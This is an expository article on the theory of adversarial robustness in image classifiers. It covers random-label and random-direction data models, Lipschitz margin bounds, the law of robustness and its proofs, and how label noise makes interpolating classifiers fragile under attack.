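# Random-label and random-direction models of data in the theory of adversarial robustness

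## What are random-label and random-direction models of data?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated distance, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong even though its true class is unchanged. For example, a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern of noise added still looks like a panda to people, but the classifier may label it as a different animal. Biggio and colleagues studied such attacks as a security problem, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named it (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Researchers still disagree about the cause.

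Many theorems about adversarial robustness concern artificial data, and two kinds recur. In the random-label model, a coin flip decides the class of each input, so the inputs carry no information about the labels. The random-direction model uses a direction drawn at random in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. This is the direction of the difference between the classes, of the classifier's weights or gradient, or of the features inside a network.

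### Perturbations, margins and Lipschitz constants

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, and a perturbation is a second list added to the first. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual ways to measure a perturbation's size: the number of changed entries (L0), the sum of the absolute changes (L1), the Euclidean length (L2) and the largest single change (L∞). For example, a change of 0.1 in every pixel of a 784-pixel image has size 0.1 under L∞ but 2.8 under L2. Distances below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

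Definitions of a successful attack also vary. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three: the classifier's answer on the changed input is wrong for that input, differs from its answer on the original, or differs from the original's true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) that these nearly coincide if the classifier is right on the original and the perturbation is too small to change the true class. They no longer do when labels are coin flips, because no rule gives the points between the training examples a true class. Theorems about purely random labels therefore tend to measure how sharply a function changes near its training points, not adversarial error in the full sense.

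The margin of a data point is its distance to the classifier's decision boundary, so it is exactly the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Computing it for a real network is hard: complete verification of the common ReLU networks is NP-complete. The Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change per unit of change in its input, gives a cheaper lower bound. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Let g be the gap between the winning score and a rival's, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of that gap. Moving the input by a distance r changes the gap by at most Lr, and the rival cannot win until the gap has shrunk to zero. So

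margin ≥ g/L.

With a gap of 0.6 and L = 3, no perturbation shorter than 0.2 can change the answer. With several rival classes, the safe distance is the smallest ratio of gap to L, so the certification methods in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) use a separate constant for each pair of classes. Brau and colleagues give a version in which L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. The safe distance is then g/(√2·L), because two scores can move in opposite directions at once.

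The inequality gives only a lower bound on the margin. The bound is exact for a linear classifier. For a network, L is the steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from the data, so the true margin can be much larger than g/L. A theorem that forces L to be large therefore removes a guarantee of safety but does not show that an adversarial example exists. This applies to the law of robustness, the result that fitting noisy labels with a small Lipschitz constant needs many more parameters than fitting them without that constraint.

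### Where the randomness enters

Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, formally state the random-label model, in which each label is +1 or −1 with probability one half, independently of the inputs. In the simplest case, the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, use almost the same model, which they call "generic data", with inputs either uniform on a sphere of radius 1 or Gaussian with length close to 1. Every classifier is right half the time on new inputs, however long it has trained, so the model isolates what interpolation (fitting every training label exactly) requires.

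Label noise is the part of the labels that the inputs do not determine. In the coin-flip model, the labels are all noise. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) study partial noise in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, where a true rule assigns the classes and each training label then flips with probability η. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measure the noise in both cases by σ², the average variance of the label given the input. For labels of ±1, pure coin flips give σ² = 1, and a 5% flip rate gives 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19. Under partial noise, unlike pure coin flips, new inputs have a true class, so accuracy and adversarial error are meaningful.

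Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, use a variant without random labels. They draw d random Gaussian points in d dimensions and give each point its own class. A natural benchmark is the minimum-distance classifier, which gives an input the label of the nearest known data point. To fool it, an attacker has to move the input at least half the distance to another point.

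In random-direction models, the inputs may be perfectly classifiable. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) draws a vector θ from a Gaussian distribution and centres one class at θ and the other at −θ, with Gaussian noise around each centre. The learner has to estimate θ from examples.

Other work makes the classifier random instead of the data. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), the input is an arbitrary fixed vector of length √d, and "with high probability" refers to the random draw of the network's weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) contains an early theorem of this type for fully connected networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove one for convolutional networks,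 which are commonly used for images. These random networks resemble real ones before training. Extending the argument to a trained network requires the extra assumption that its gradient still behaves like a random direction.

The feature vectors can also be random. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), an attacker can change many overlapping features slightly, and the small effects add up to a large change in one target feature. Treating these directions as random is an idealisation. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that correlations in the inputs constrain how the features are arranged, so the overlaps in a trained network have a pattern.

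| Variant | What it assumes | Question it can answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin-flip labels | Gaussian or spherical inputs; labels independent of them | How large, or how steep, must a function be to fit pure noise? |
| Partial label noise | A true rule, with some training labels flipped | Does fitting the wrong labels endanger correctly classified inputs nearby? |
| One class per random point | Gaussian points, each with its own label | How far does a network fall short of the best achievable robustness? |
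| Random class signal | Two noisy classes centred on θ and −θ, with θ unknown | How many more examples does robustness need than accuracy? |
| Random weights or gradient | Any fixed input; a classifier with random weights, or a gradient like a random vector | How small a change flips the output of a typical network? |
| Random feature vectors | More features than dimensions | How much can an attacker gain from many small overlaps? |

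### The geometry of random vectors

All of these variants rely on the fact that two random directions in high dimension are almost perpendicular. If u and v are unit vectors in d dimensions and v is uniform on the sphere, we can rotate the coordinate axes so that u lies along the first one. The inner product of u and v is then v's first coordinate. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The inner product therefore has a typical size of 1/√d and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

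Large exceptions are very rare. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that at most (1/h)·exp(−(d−1)h²/2) of the volume of a solid d-dimensional unit ball lies farther than h from the equator. For d = 784 and h = 0.2, this is less than one part in a million.

Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, calculates average lengths, distances and inner products for points whose d coordinates are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The squared length averages d. Each coordinate of the difference between two points has variance 2, so the squared distance averages 2d. The inner product has mean 0 and variance d. Lengths therefore cluster around √d and distances around √(2d), as Pythagoras' theorem gives for two sides of length √d at a right angle. The variance of the length is at most 2 in any dimension, so the spread relative to the length shrinks to zero as d grows. In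 Wegner's simulation of 100 random points in 10,000 dimensions, the average length was 100.03 and the average distance was 141.50, against predictions of 100 and 141.42.

The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 grey pixels, so d = 784 and √d = 28. Two random unit vectors in that space typically have an inner product of about 0.036, which is about two degrees from a right angle, and random points of length 28 are about 39.6 apart. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, and √d is about 388. The typical inner product falls to 0.0026, about 0.15 degrees from a right angle, and random points of length 388 are about 549 apart.

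(Some papers scale the inputs to length √d and others to length 1. A perturbation of size 1 on the first scale has size 1/√d on the second, so bounds from different papers need converting before anyone compares them.)

Random points are far apart, which leaves room for a robust classifier. In 784 dimensions, the minimum-distance classifier withstands perturbations of almost 20. Bubeck and colleagues observe that if points are scaled to unit length and their number grows only polynomially with d, all pairs are at least 1 apart with high probability, so some smooth function fits any choice of labels. But when points have length √d, a given point's component along a random direction is only about 1. A linear classifier that depends on one such direction therefore changes its answer after a move of order ‖x‖/√d along it, where ‖x‖ is the input's length, although random noise of that size would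 rarely change the answer.

How much of this applies to real images depends on the appropriate value of d. Pixels are far from independent, and Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that MNIST digits vary in only slightly more than 10 dimensions. At d = 10, the typical inner product of two random unit vectors is about 0.3, which is too large to call them nearly perpendicular.

### Why theorists choose such data

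These models are attractive partly because they allow exact calculations. For example, a linear classifier can separate coin-flip labels on up to about twice as many points as there are dimensions, or about 1,568 points for d = 784. Gerace and colleagues trace more than four decades of work in statistical physics on the underlying question of how many random patterns a simple classifier can store.

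Random labels also rule out hidden structure. A network that does well on photographs may be using some regularity that nobody has described. Coin-flip labels have no such regularity, so whatever the network does with them is the result of fitting the training set.

The remaining reason concerns lower bounds, which are proofs that a task needs at least a certain number of examples or parameters. Schmidt and colleagues regard the simplicity of their model as a strength, because if robust learning needs many examples even for two Gaussian clouds, it needs at least as many for any more complicated distribution that can imitate them. This argument is sound for a random class signal but applies less well to random labels, since most real labels do follow from the image. Bubeck and Sellke need σ² to be positive because, without noise, the family of functions under study might contain a smooth classifier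 with perfect accuracy, and then no lower bound could hold. A random-label bound therefore gives the minimum number of parameters needed to smoothly fit the noisy part of the labels.

Xiong and colleagues examined 77 papers on how data affect robustness and concluded that most formal derivations use simple synthetic distributions whose assumptions are unrealistic compared with real datasets.

### Three kinds of claim

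Papers in this field often use similar words for claims of very different strength. Some theorems cover every classifier of a given type. Bubeck and Sellke's bound holds simultaneously for all functions in a family whose error on the data is below the noise level, and Schmidt and colleagues' bound holds for any learning algorithm with too few examples. Better training cannot overcome either limit. The theorems about random weights are weaker than they may sound, because they cover most networks under a particular random draw, and training is meant to move the weights away from what is typical of that draw.

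Other theorems concern the classifiers that training produces. Gradient descent may arrive at a fragile classifier even when a robust one exists. Vardi and colleagues proved a result of this sort in 2022 for two-layer ReLU networks. Gao and colleagues point out that this proof requires data points with small inner products, a property of the data set that random points in high dimension have.

The most ambitious claim is that real classifiers are fragile for the same reason as those in the model. Gao and colleagues make this claim in their paper's title, attributing fragility to "feature compression", a classifier's reliance on only a small component of the difference between two classes. A theorem about Gaussian points cannot establish this without evidence that real data meet its assumptions, or that changing the supposed cause changes the fragility. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison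 with real image collections "highly speculative".

A correct prediction does not show that a theorem's assumptions are true. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested a related family of theorems, which derive fragility from the assumption that each class spreads smoothly over a high-dimensional space. They reduced the same photographs to a range of resolutions and found that attacks get easier as the dimension rises, as the theorems predict. But they also found that the image classes occupy an ever smaller part of the space, which contradicts the assumption. Rival accounts also conflict with some evidence. One holds that classifiers are reliable on natural-looking inputs and brittle only just outside them, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites experiments by Stutz and colleagues that found adversarial examples among the natural-looking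 inputs too.

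## Why does fitting random labels make a classifier sensitive to small changes?

Random points in high dimension are far enough apart that some smooth function can fit any random labels. But a model with few adjustable parameters usually cannot represent that function, and the functions it can fit to the labels are steeper. Linear classifiers are a good place to start because their best possible margin has an exact formula.

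### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier takes the inner product w·x of the input x with a weight vector w and answers +1 or −1 according to its sign. If w has length 1, the size of w·x is the input's distance from the boundary. Suppose there are n inputs, each with d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and n coin-flip labels. In 1988, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated the largest margin κ that a single w can give to all n points at once. When n and d are large,

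d/n = (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at κ and Φ is the area under it to the left of κ.

If we choose a direction w without looking at the labels, a point's score in favour of its own label is a standard Gaussian variable, which may fall short of κ. The average squared shortfall is (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ), which appears on the right-hand side. Gardner's relation therefore means that a linear classifier can make up a total squared shortfall of at most d.

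At κ = 0, the right-hand side is 1/2, which gives the familiar limit of n = 2d. Gerace and colleagues note that this threshold is the same for any full-rank data, and that otherwise the rank of the data replaces d. At κ = 1, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.925, so n is about 0.52d. For d = 784, the relation gives:

| Random labels fitted | Best margin κ | Margin as a share of the inputs' length (28) |
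| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,568 | 0 | 0% |
| 784 | 0.47 | 1.7% |
| 407 | 1 | 3.6% |
| 157 | 2 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 9.3% |

These margins are small. For 407 labels, the best margin is about a twentieth of the minimum-distance classifier's margin on the same points. In Gardner's solution, a fraction Φ(κ) of the training points lies at exactly the minimum margin, or 84% for κ = 1.

The rest of this section uses inputs of length about 1 and outputs of +1 and −1. Dividing the inputs by √d shrinks the margin to κ/√d. The output has to rise from 0 to 1 over that distance, so the slope is √d/κ. When n is much smaller than d, Gardner's relation reduces to κ ≈ √(d/n), and the slope is about √n. Geometrically, the n inputs are nearly perpendicular and w needs a component of size 1 along each of them, so by Pythagoras' theorem its length is about √n. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the smoothest linear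 fit has slope at most √(2n) when n is at most a small fraction of d.

An attacker who moves the input along the weight vector w benefits from all n components at once. The classifier is steep in that direction because the single vector w has to fit every label.

### The conjecture for two-layer networks

A network with more neurons can divide the labels among them. A two-layer network with m neurons computes m weighted sums of the input's coordinates, applies a fixed function to each (the activation, often the ReLU, max(0, t)), and outputs a weighted sum of the results. In 2020, Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that, with high probability over random inputs and coin-flip labels, every such network that fits all n labels has a Lipschitz constant L of at least

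L ≥ c√(n/m),

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on n, m or d. They called this trade-off between size and smoothness a law of robustness.

If n = 60,000, the number of training images in MNIST, and the network has 600 neurons, then √(n/m) is 10. An exact fit outputs +1 or −1 at each training point, so the margin that L guarantees is 1/L. Ignoring the constant c, this is at most 0.1, while the points lie about 1.41 apart. With 60,000 neurons, √(n/m) is 1, and the bound adds no constraint, because two points with opposite labels at a distance of 1.41 already require a slope of 2/1.41, or about 1.4.

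The smallest network that can fit the labels has roughly n/d neurons, or about 77 for 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. The conjectured slope for a network of this size is √(60,000/77), or about 28, and in general it is about √d. A network would therefore need about d times as many neurons to fit random labels smoothly as it needs to fit them at all.

One neuron per data point is enough for a smooth fit. For a training point xᵢ, Bubeck and colleagues use the neuron 10·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9). Its output is 1 at xᵢ and 0 wherever xᵢ·x is below 0.9, including at every other training point. The regions where different neurons are active do not overlap. The sum of the n neurons, each with the sign of its label, therefore fits every label and has slope at most 10 on the sphere, however large n is.

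With fewer neurons, each one must fit n/m points. The linear calculation suggests a weight vector of length √(n/m), which matches the conjecture. Bubeck and colleagues built such a network but could guarantee only a slope of at most about n/m, up to a logarithmic factor, because several steep neurons may be active at the same input. They reached √(n/m) for the smallest networks, but only with approximate fitting and for particular values of n.

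They also proved the lower bound in some cases. One of the proofs uses only the fact that a network with m neurons depends on its input through m directions:

1. Pair each input labelled +1 with an input labelled −1. The difference between the two has length about √2.
2. Only the part of the difference that lies in the network's m directions affects the output. Its typical length is √(2m/d), because a random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all d directions.
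3. The output has to change by 2 over that short distance, so the slope is at least about √(2d/m).

Training can choose the m directions after seeing the data. But when n is at least d, the differences are spread so evenly that no choice of m directions captures much more than a proportional share of them. This gives a lower bound of c√(d/m) for any activation, which matches the conjecture when n is close to d and is weaker when n is larger.

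To test the conjecture, Bubeck and colleagues trained ReLU networks on up to 2,000 random labels and recorded the steepest gradient among 1,000 new random points, which rose linearly with √(n/m). In a second experiment, with 10,000 labels and a dimension d between 10 and 5,000, the steepest gradient stayed roughly constant with one neuron per label and grew like √d with 10n/d neurons. Sampling can miss the steepest point, so these measurements are only lower bounds on L.

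### The general theorem

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a bound for any family of functions with p adjustable parameters, including deep networks. The theorem has three conditions. The parameters must be at most polynomially large in n and d, and the function must depend smoothly on them. The labels must contain noise, with average variance σ² above zero. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property that every smooth function is nearly constant over most of the distribution. Then, with high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is at least ε below σ² satisfies

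L ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. For an exact fit of coin-flip labels, ε and σ are both 1 and the bound is √(nd/p). A two-layer network has about md parameters, so this agrees with the conjectured √(n/m).

Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a function whose slope stays bounded takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. For 60,000 labels on 784-pixel inputs, that means about 47 million parameters instead of 60,000.

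#### How the proof works

The proof begins with isoperimetry. Formally, for every function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most

2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

Here c is a constant of the input distribution, equal to 1 for Gaussian inputs of length about 1. An exact fit needs outputs of both +1 and −1, and at least one of these differs from the function's average by 1 or more. For d = 784, the probability that a random input receives that output is below 2·exp(−392) if L = 1 and at most 4% if L = 10. If L = 28, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

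For exact fitting of coin-flip labels, the argument then runs as follows:

1. Fix one function before drawing the data. About half of the labels require the output that this function rarely gives. The inputs are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that the function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.
2. Training chooses a function after seeing the labels, so the proof has to cover every function that it might choose. If there are N candidates, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times the chance for a single one. This step is called a union bound, and it gives exp(log N − nd/L²). The result is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/log N).
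3. A network's parameters vary continuously, so the family is infinite. Bubeck and Sellke therefore place a fine grid over the parameter space, so that every function in the family is almost identical to one on the grid. This finite set is called a net. With p parameters, the number of grid points is some number to the power p, and log N is p times a logarithmic factor.

Putting this value of log N into the second step gives L ≥ √(nd/p), up to the logarithm.

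Most real labels are not purely random, and training may stop short of an exact fit. To cover these cases, Bubeck and Sellke split each label into the average label for that input and a noise term zᵢ. Expanding the squared error shows that if the training error is ε below σ², then the average of f(xᵢ)·zᵢ over the training set is almost certainly at least ε/4, which means the function has matched some of the noise. A constant function cannot match the noise, because the noise averages out. A smooth function is nearly constant, varying by about L/√d, so its average product with n noise terms is typically about σL/√(nd). For n = 60,000, d = 784 and L = σ = 1, this is about 1/6,900. Picking the best function from the net multiplies this figure by roughly √p. The match with the noise can therefore reach a fixed level only if L√p is comparable to √(nd).

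#### How tight the bound is

Apart from constants and logarithms, no better bound of this form is possible. Bubeck and Sellke construct a function with n(d + 1) parameters and a bounded slope by storing all n training points and placing a smooth bump at each. To save parameters, they first project the inputs onto fewer dimensions, which makes the function steeper, and this is the trade-off in the formula. For example, keeping 16 of 784 dimensions cuts the number of parameters about 46-fold, but it shrinks the distances between points by a factor of √(784/16) = 7, so the bumps have to be 7 times as steep.

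The theorem shows how the required slope scales with n, d and p, but it gives no useful number for a network with 600 neurons and about 472,000 parameters. Without constants, the formula gives L ≥ 10 for this network. The version of the theorem for a finite set of functions contains an explicit factor of 10,000, which reduces the guarantee to about 0.1, below the slope of 1.4 that any exact fit needs.

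### Where the assumptions matter

Label noise ensures that no single smooth function fits every training set, and the factor d comes from isoperimetry. Real data often form clusters, and a smooth function can take different values on different clusters, so the data as a whole may violate isoperimetry. The theorem still holds for a mixture of clusters if each one satisfies isoperimetry and their number is small compared with n. Within each cluster, a smooth function is nearly constant and the noise averages out. Data on a curved surface of lower dimension can also qualify, with the surface's dimension in place of d, so Bubeck and Sellke use an estimated effective dimension when they compare the bound with MNIST and ImageNet networks.

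The limit on the size of the weights keeps the net finite. It enters the bound only through a logarithm, so making it a thousand times larger barely changes the bound. An earlier bound for two-layer networks, from *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021), depends on the weights much more strongly. It states that L ≥ (c/AB)·√(n/m), where A and B are the largest allowed lengths of the output weight vector and of each neuron's weight vector. Raising both limits tenfold lowers this bound a hundredfold. The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a family can match random ±1 labels on a given set of inputs.

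The law still applies to a network made smaller after training. In distillation, for example, engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. According to Bubeck and Sellke, the small network's slope can improve on the bound for its own size by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large one. If only s of a network's p parameters are nonzero, s replaces p in the formula, again up to a logarithmic factor.

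#### A counterexample with enormous weights

Without any limit on the weights, the law can fail completely. Bubeck and Sellke describe a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that fits most of an exponentially large set of random labels. The construction works like this:

1. Divide the sphere into 2ᵈ cells according to the signs of the d coordinates, and leave out thin strips along the borders. If n is at most 2ᵈ/100, at least three quarters of the training points are likely to be alone in their cells.
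2. There are 2 to the power 2ᵈ ways to assign +1 or −1 to the cells. For each one, there is a function that takes those values on the cells and changes smoothly across the strips, with a slope of order d^1.5.
3. Number all of these functions and build a network whose single parameter a selects one of them. For any labels, some value of a gives the right answer at every point that is alone in its cell.

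With p = 1, the formula would require a slope of about √(nd), which grows exponentially with d when n is near its limit of 2ᵈ/100. The network's slope grows only as d^1.5. The law does not hold for this network because its one parameter can be as large as 2^(2ᵈ), which is enough to encode a complete table of labels.

Nobody would train such a network, because its activation function comes from an existence theorem and Bubeck and Sellke could not write it down. They left open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction. The example still shows that a parameter count measures a model's capacity only if each parameter has limited precision or size.

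### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

The original conjecture placed no limit on the weights, so Bubeck and Sellke's theorem did not settle it. In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved it up to one logarithm for every continuous piecewise-linear activation, including the ReLU. For an exact fit of coin-flip labels by a ReLU network, the bound is

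L ≥ c√(n/(m·log(Cmnd))).

With n = 60,000, d = 784 and m = 600, the logarithm is about 24 if C = 1. Without the logarithm, √(n/m) is 10. Including it lowers the value to about 2, before multiplying by the constant c.

The main difficulty is that the weights are unlimited, so no finite net can cover them. Shmalo solves this by covering the functions themselves, using a property called kink rigidity. A ReLU neuron bends the network's output along the hyperplane where the neuron's weighted sum is zero. Neurons that share a hyperplane can be merged into one by adding their coefficients. After merging, crossing a hyperplane at a point that lies on no other hyperplane changes the slope by exactly the merged coefficient. The slopes on both sides lie between −L and L, so the coefficient is at most 2L in absolute value.

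A smooth function can therefore hide huge weights only if they cancel exactly. For example, two neurons with coefficients of +10,000 and −10,000 on the same hyperplane cancel, and merging removes them. If their hyperplanes are slightly apart, the thin strip between them has a slope of about 10,000, and the function is not smooth. After merging, every smooth function has a description with moderate coefficients, and the rest of Bubeck and Sellke's argument applies. (On a sphere, the limit on the coefficients contains an extra geometric factor, and the argument needs at least three dimensions.)

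The bound depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes, so duplicate neurons do not help. The same holds if the neurons share weights, as in a convolutional layer.

Several questions are still open. Nobody has shown whether the logarithm is necessary. Kink rigidity does not extend to smooth activations, because two neurons with nearly equal thresholds and coefficients of 1/η and −1/η can sum to a smooth function even as η shrinks to zero. For a single neuron, Shmalo proved a bound of c√n for every Lipschitz activation when n is large enough compared with d, but only partial results are known for wider networks.

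It is also unclear whether two-layer networks with far fewer than n neurons can reach a slope near √(n/m). Shmalo trained networks on 192 randomly labelled points in 24 dimensions while penalising an upper bound on their slope. Going from 24 to 384 neurons lowered √(n/m) from 2.83 to 0.71, but the measured slope fell only from 5.52 to 4.75. This differs from the straight-line trend in the 2020 experiments. Shmalo did not run the optimisation to its true minimum, so training may have missed smoother networks.

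### Data without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker version of the law for any input distribution within a ball of radius 1. They showed that L is at least of order √(n/p), again with noisy labels and a limit on the weights. Their proof follows the same steps but replaces isoperimetry with the weaker fact that a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot vary by more than L times the diameter of the ball. This limit does not tighten as the dimension d grows, so the factor d disappears from the lower bound on L.

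For 60,000 labels, the bound no longer rules out a smooth fit with about 60,000 parameters, whereas with isoperimetry it would require 47 million. Wu and colleagues conclude that moderate overparameterisation may be enough on general data, though a weaker lower bound does not show that a smooth network of that size exists. The bound is weaker because the theorem must also cover inputs that vary in only one or two directions, for which requiring 784 times as many parameters would make no sense. Data that spread over more directions may need many more parameters.

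Wu and colleagues also present their result as a proof of the 2020 conjecture for networks with limited weights, but they state the conjecture in terms of the number of parameters instead of the number of neurons. A two-layer network with m neurons and d-dimensional inputs has about md parameters, so their bound is √(n/(md)), which is weaker than the conjectured √(n/m) by a factor of √d. They make the same substitution when they claim that the bound is tight.

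A second theorem in the paper shows that any function that fits noisy labels, whatever its number of parameters, must have a Lipschitz constant L at least of order n^(1/d), because points in a bounded space get closer together as n grows. This bound matters only when n is exponentially large in d. For 60,000 points, n^(1/d) is about 1.01 in 784 dimensions and only about 3 in 10 dimensions.

### What a large Lipschitz constant implies

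The law of robustness bounds a function's steepest slope, which may lie far from typical inputs. For example, the network with one neuron per data point is flat except in a small cap around each training point. In 784 dimensions, these caps together cover a negligible part of the sphere, so the network's slope at a new random input is almost certainly zero. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so no bound on the average slope could replace the bound on the largest one. Proving that typical inputs have adversarial examples nearby requires analyzing the function near those inputs, as Gardner's calculation does for the training points of a linear classifier.

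Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the law and robust error on new data a "fantastic open problem". In February 2026, More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took a step towards it. They let an attacker move each input by up to ρ and compare the squared error under attack on new data with the same error on the training set. On new data, no function can have a mean squared error below σ². On the training set, the attack can raise the error of an exact fit from zero to at most (Lρ)². The gap between the two is therefore at least

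σ² − (Lρ)².

For coin-flip labels and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.99 if L = 1. If L = 10, the formula gives only a lower bound of zero. The guaranteed gap is largest for smooth functions, and larger still without an attack. The gap comes from memorising noise, which cannot help on new data, so it is not evidence of adversarial fragility.

More and colleagues then reverse the argument to get lower bounds on L. For the whole class of functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). For functions with small error under attack, it also depends on ρ. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so they still don't relate a network's size to its robust error on new data. The bounds are also informative only when n^(−1/d) is small, and for 60,000 inputs in 784 dimensions it is 0.99.

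The law also applies only if the model fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level avoids the bound, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping improved adversarially trained networks. A small model can therefore be smooth if it doesn't fit the noisy labels. If it fits them exactly, even flipping just 5% of the labels gives a σ² of 0.19 and a lower bound that is 44% of its value for labels chosen by coin flips.

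## Does a small share of wrong labels do the same harm?

In most real data sets, only a few labels are wrong. A network that fits every label, including the wrong ones, can still classify nearly all new inputs correctly, because each wrong label may cause errors only in a small region around its point. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. But an attacker can move a test input into one of those regions. If the training data are dense enough, most test inputs are close enough to a mislabelled training point for an attacker to do this, so accuracy under attack can collapse while ordinary accuracy barely changes.

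### A mislabelled neighbour

Sanyal and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. It requires K balls of radius ρ that meet three conditions:

- Together, the balls contain at least a share c₁ of the data distribution.
- Each ball contains at least a share c₂/K.
- All points in a ball have the same true class.

Each training label then flips independently with probability η. If the number of training examples n satisfies

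n ≥ (K/(c₂η))·log(K/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ under perturbations of size 2ρ.

The result holds because, with this many examples, every ball probably contains at least one flipped training point. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker can move any test input in the ball onto the flipped point. The classifier has fitted the wrong label there, so it gives the wrong answer.

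If a ball contains k training points and the noise rate is η, the chance that at least one point has a wrong label is 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ. At a noise rate of 5%, this is 64% for 20 points and 99.4% for 100 points. At 1%, the chances are 18% and 63%. For the full theorem, suppose 100 balls of equal weight contain 90% of the data, with η = 5% and δ = 1%. About 20,500 training examples are then enough to force an adversarial error of 90%. That is about 184 examples per ball, about nine of which have wrong labels.

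The ordinary test error can still be zero, because a classifier could follow the true rule everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training points, and a new input almost never coincides with one of them.

### Experiments on digits and photographs

In their first, simple test, Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels of one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. They trained a four-layer network on these examples and attacked it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input to increase the network's error. The attack kept every pixel within about 0.25 of its original value.

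The result depended on whether the network could memorise the wrong labels. When the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, the network could not, because the examples were too similar, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. At 0.3, the network began to memorise the wrong labels, and adversarial error rose rapidly while test error stayed very low. At 0.5, the network fitted every label, and adversarial error rose more than test error.

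Sanyal and colleagues also plotted the activity of the network's last hidden layer and found that most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points. This fits the idea of a mislabelled neighbour, but only in that layer's activity, not in pixel space. At a variance of 0.3, two noisy copies of the same image differ by about 0.6 in a typical pixel, but the attack could change each pixel by only 0.25. It therefore could not turn any test image into a mislabelled training image, so the theorem does not explain the result.

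They then randomised some of the labels in the full MNIST set and in CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Adversarial error rose much faster than test error for a convolutional network on MNIST and for three standard architectures on CIFAR-10. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, read approximate values off the curves for DenseNet121, one of the three. With 10% label noise, adversarial error reached 80% at a perturbation of 0.004 per pixel, about one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. With 70% noise, a perturbation of 0.001 was enough to reach the same error.

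### How much data the argument needs

The condition that each ball contains only one class is doubtful for photographs. In CIFAR-10, images from different classes are about as close together as images from the same class. Paleka and Sanyal proved a version without this condition. Take any closed and bounded region that contains a share μ of the data, and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. If

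n ≥ (8N/(μη))·log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the noisy labels has an adversarial error of at least μ/4 under perturbations of size ρ. The factor of 4 comes from two halvings. The proof considers only the more common class, which makes up at least half of the region's data, and then only the balls dense enough to catch a mislabelled point, which cover at least half of that class.

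However, N usually grows exponentially with the dimension. For MNIST and a perturbation of 0.2 per pixel, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem requires more than 10^784 examples, whereas the experiments showed the effect with 50,000.

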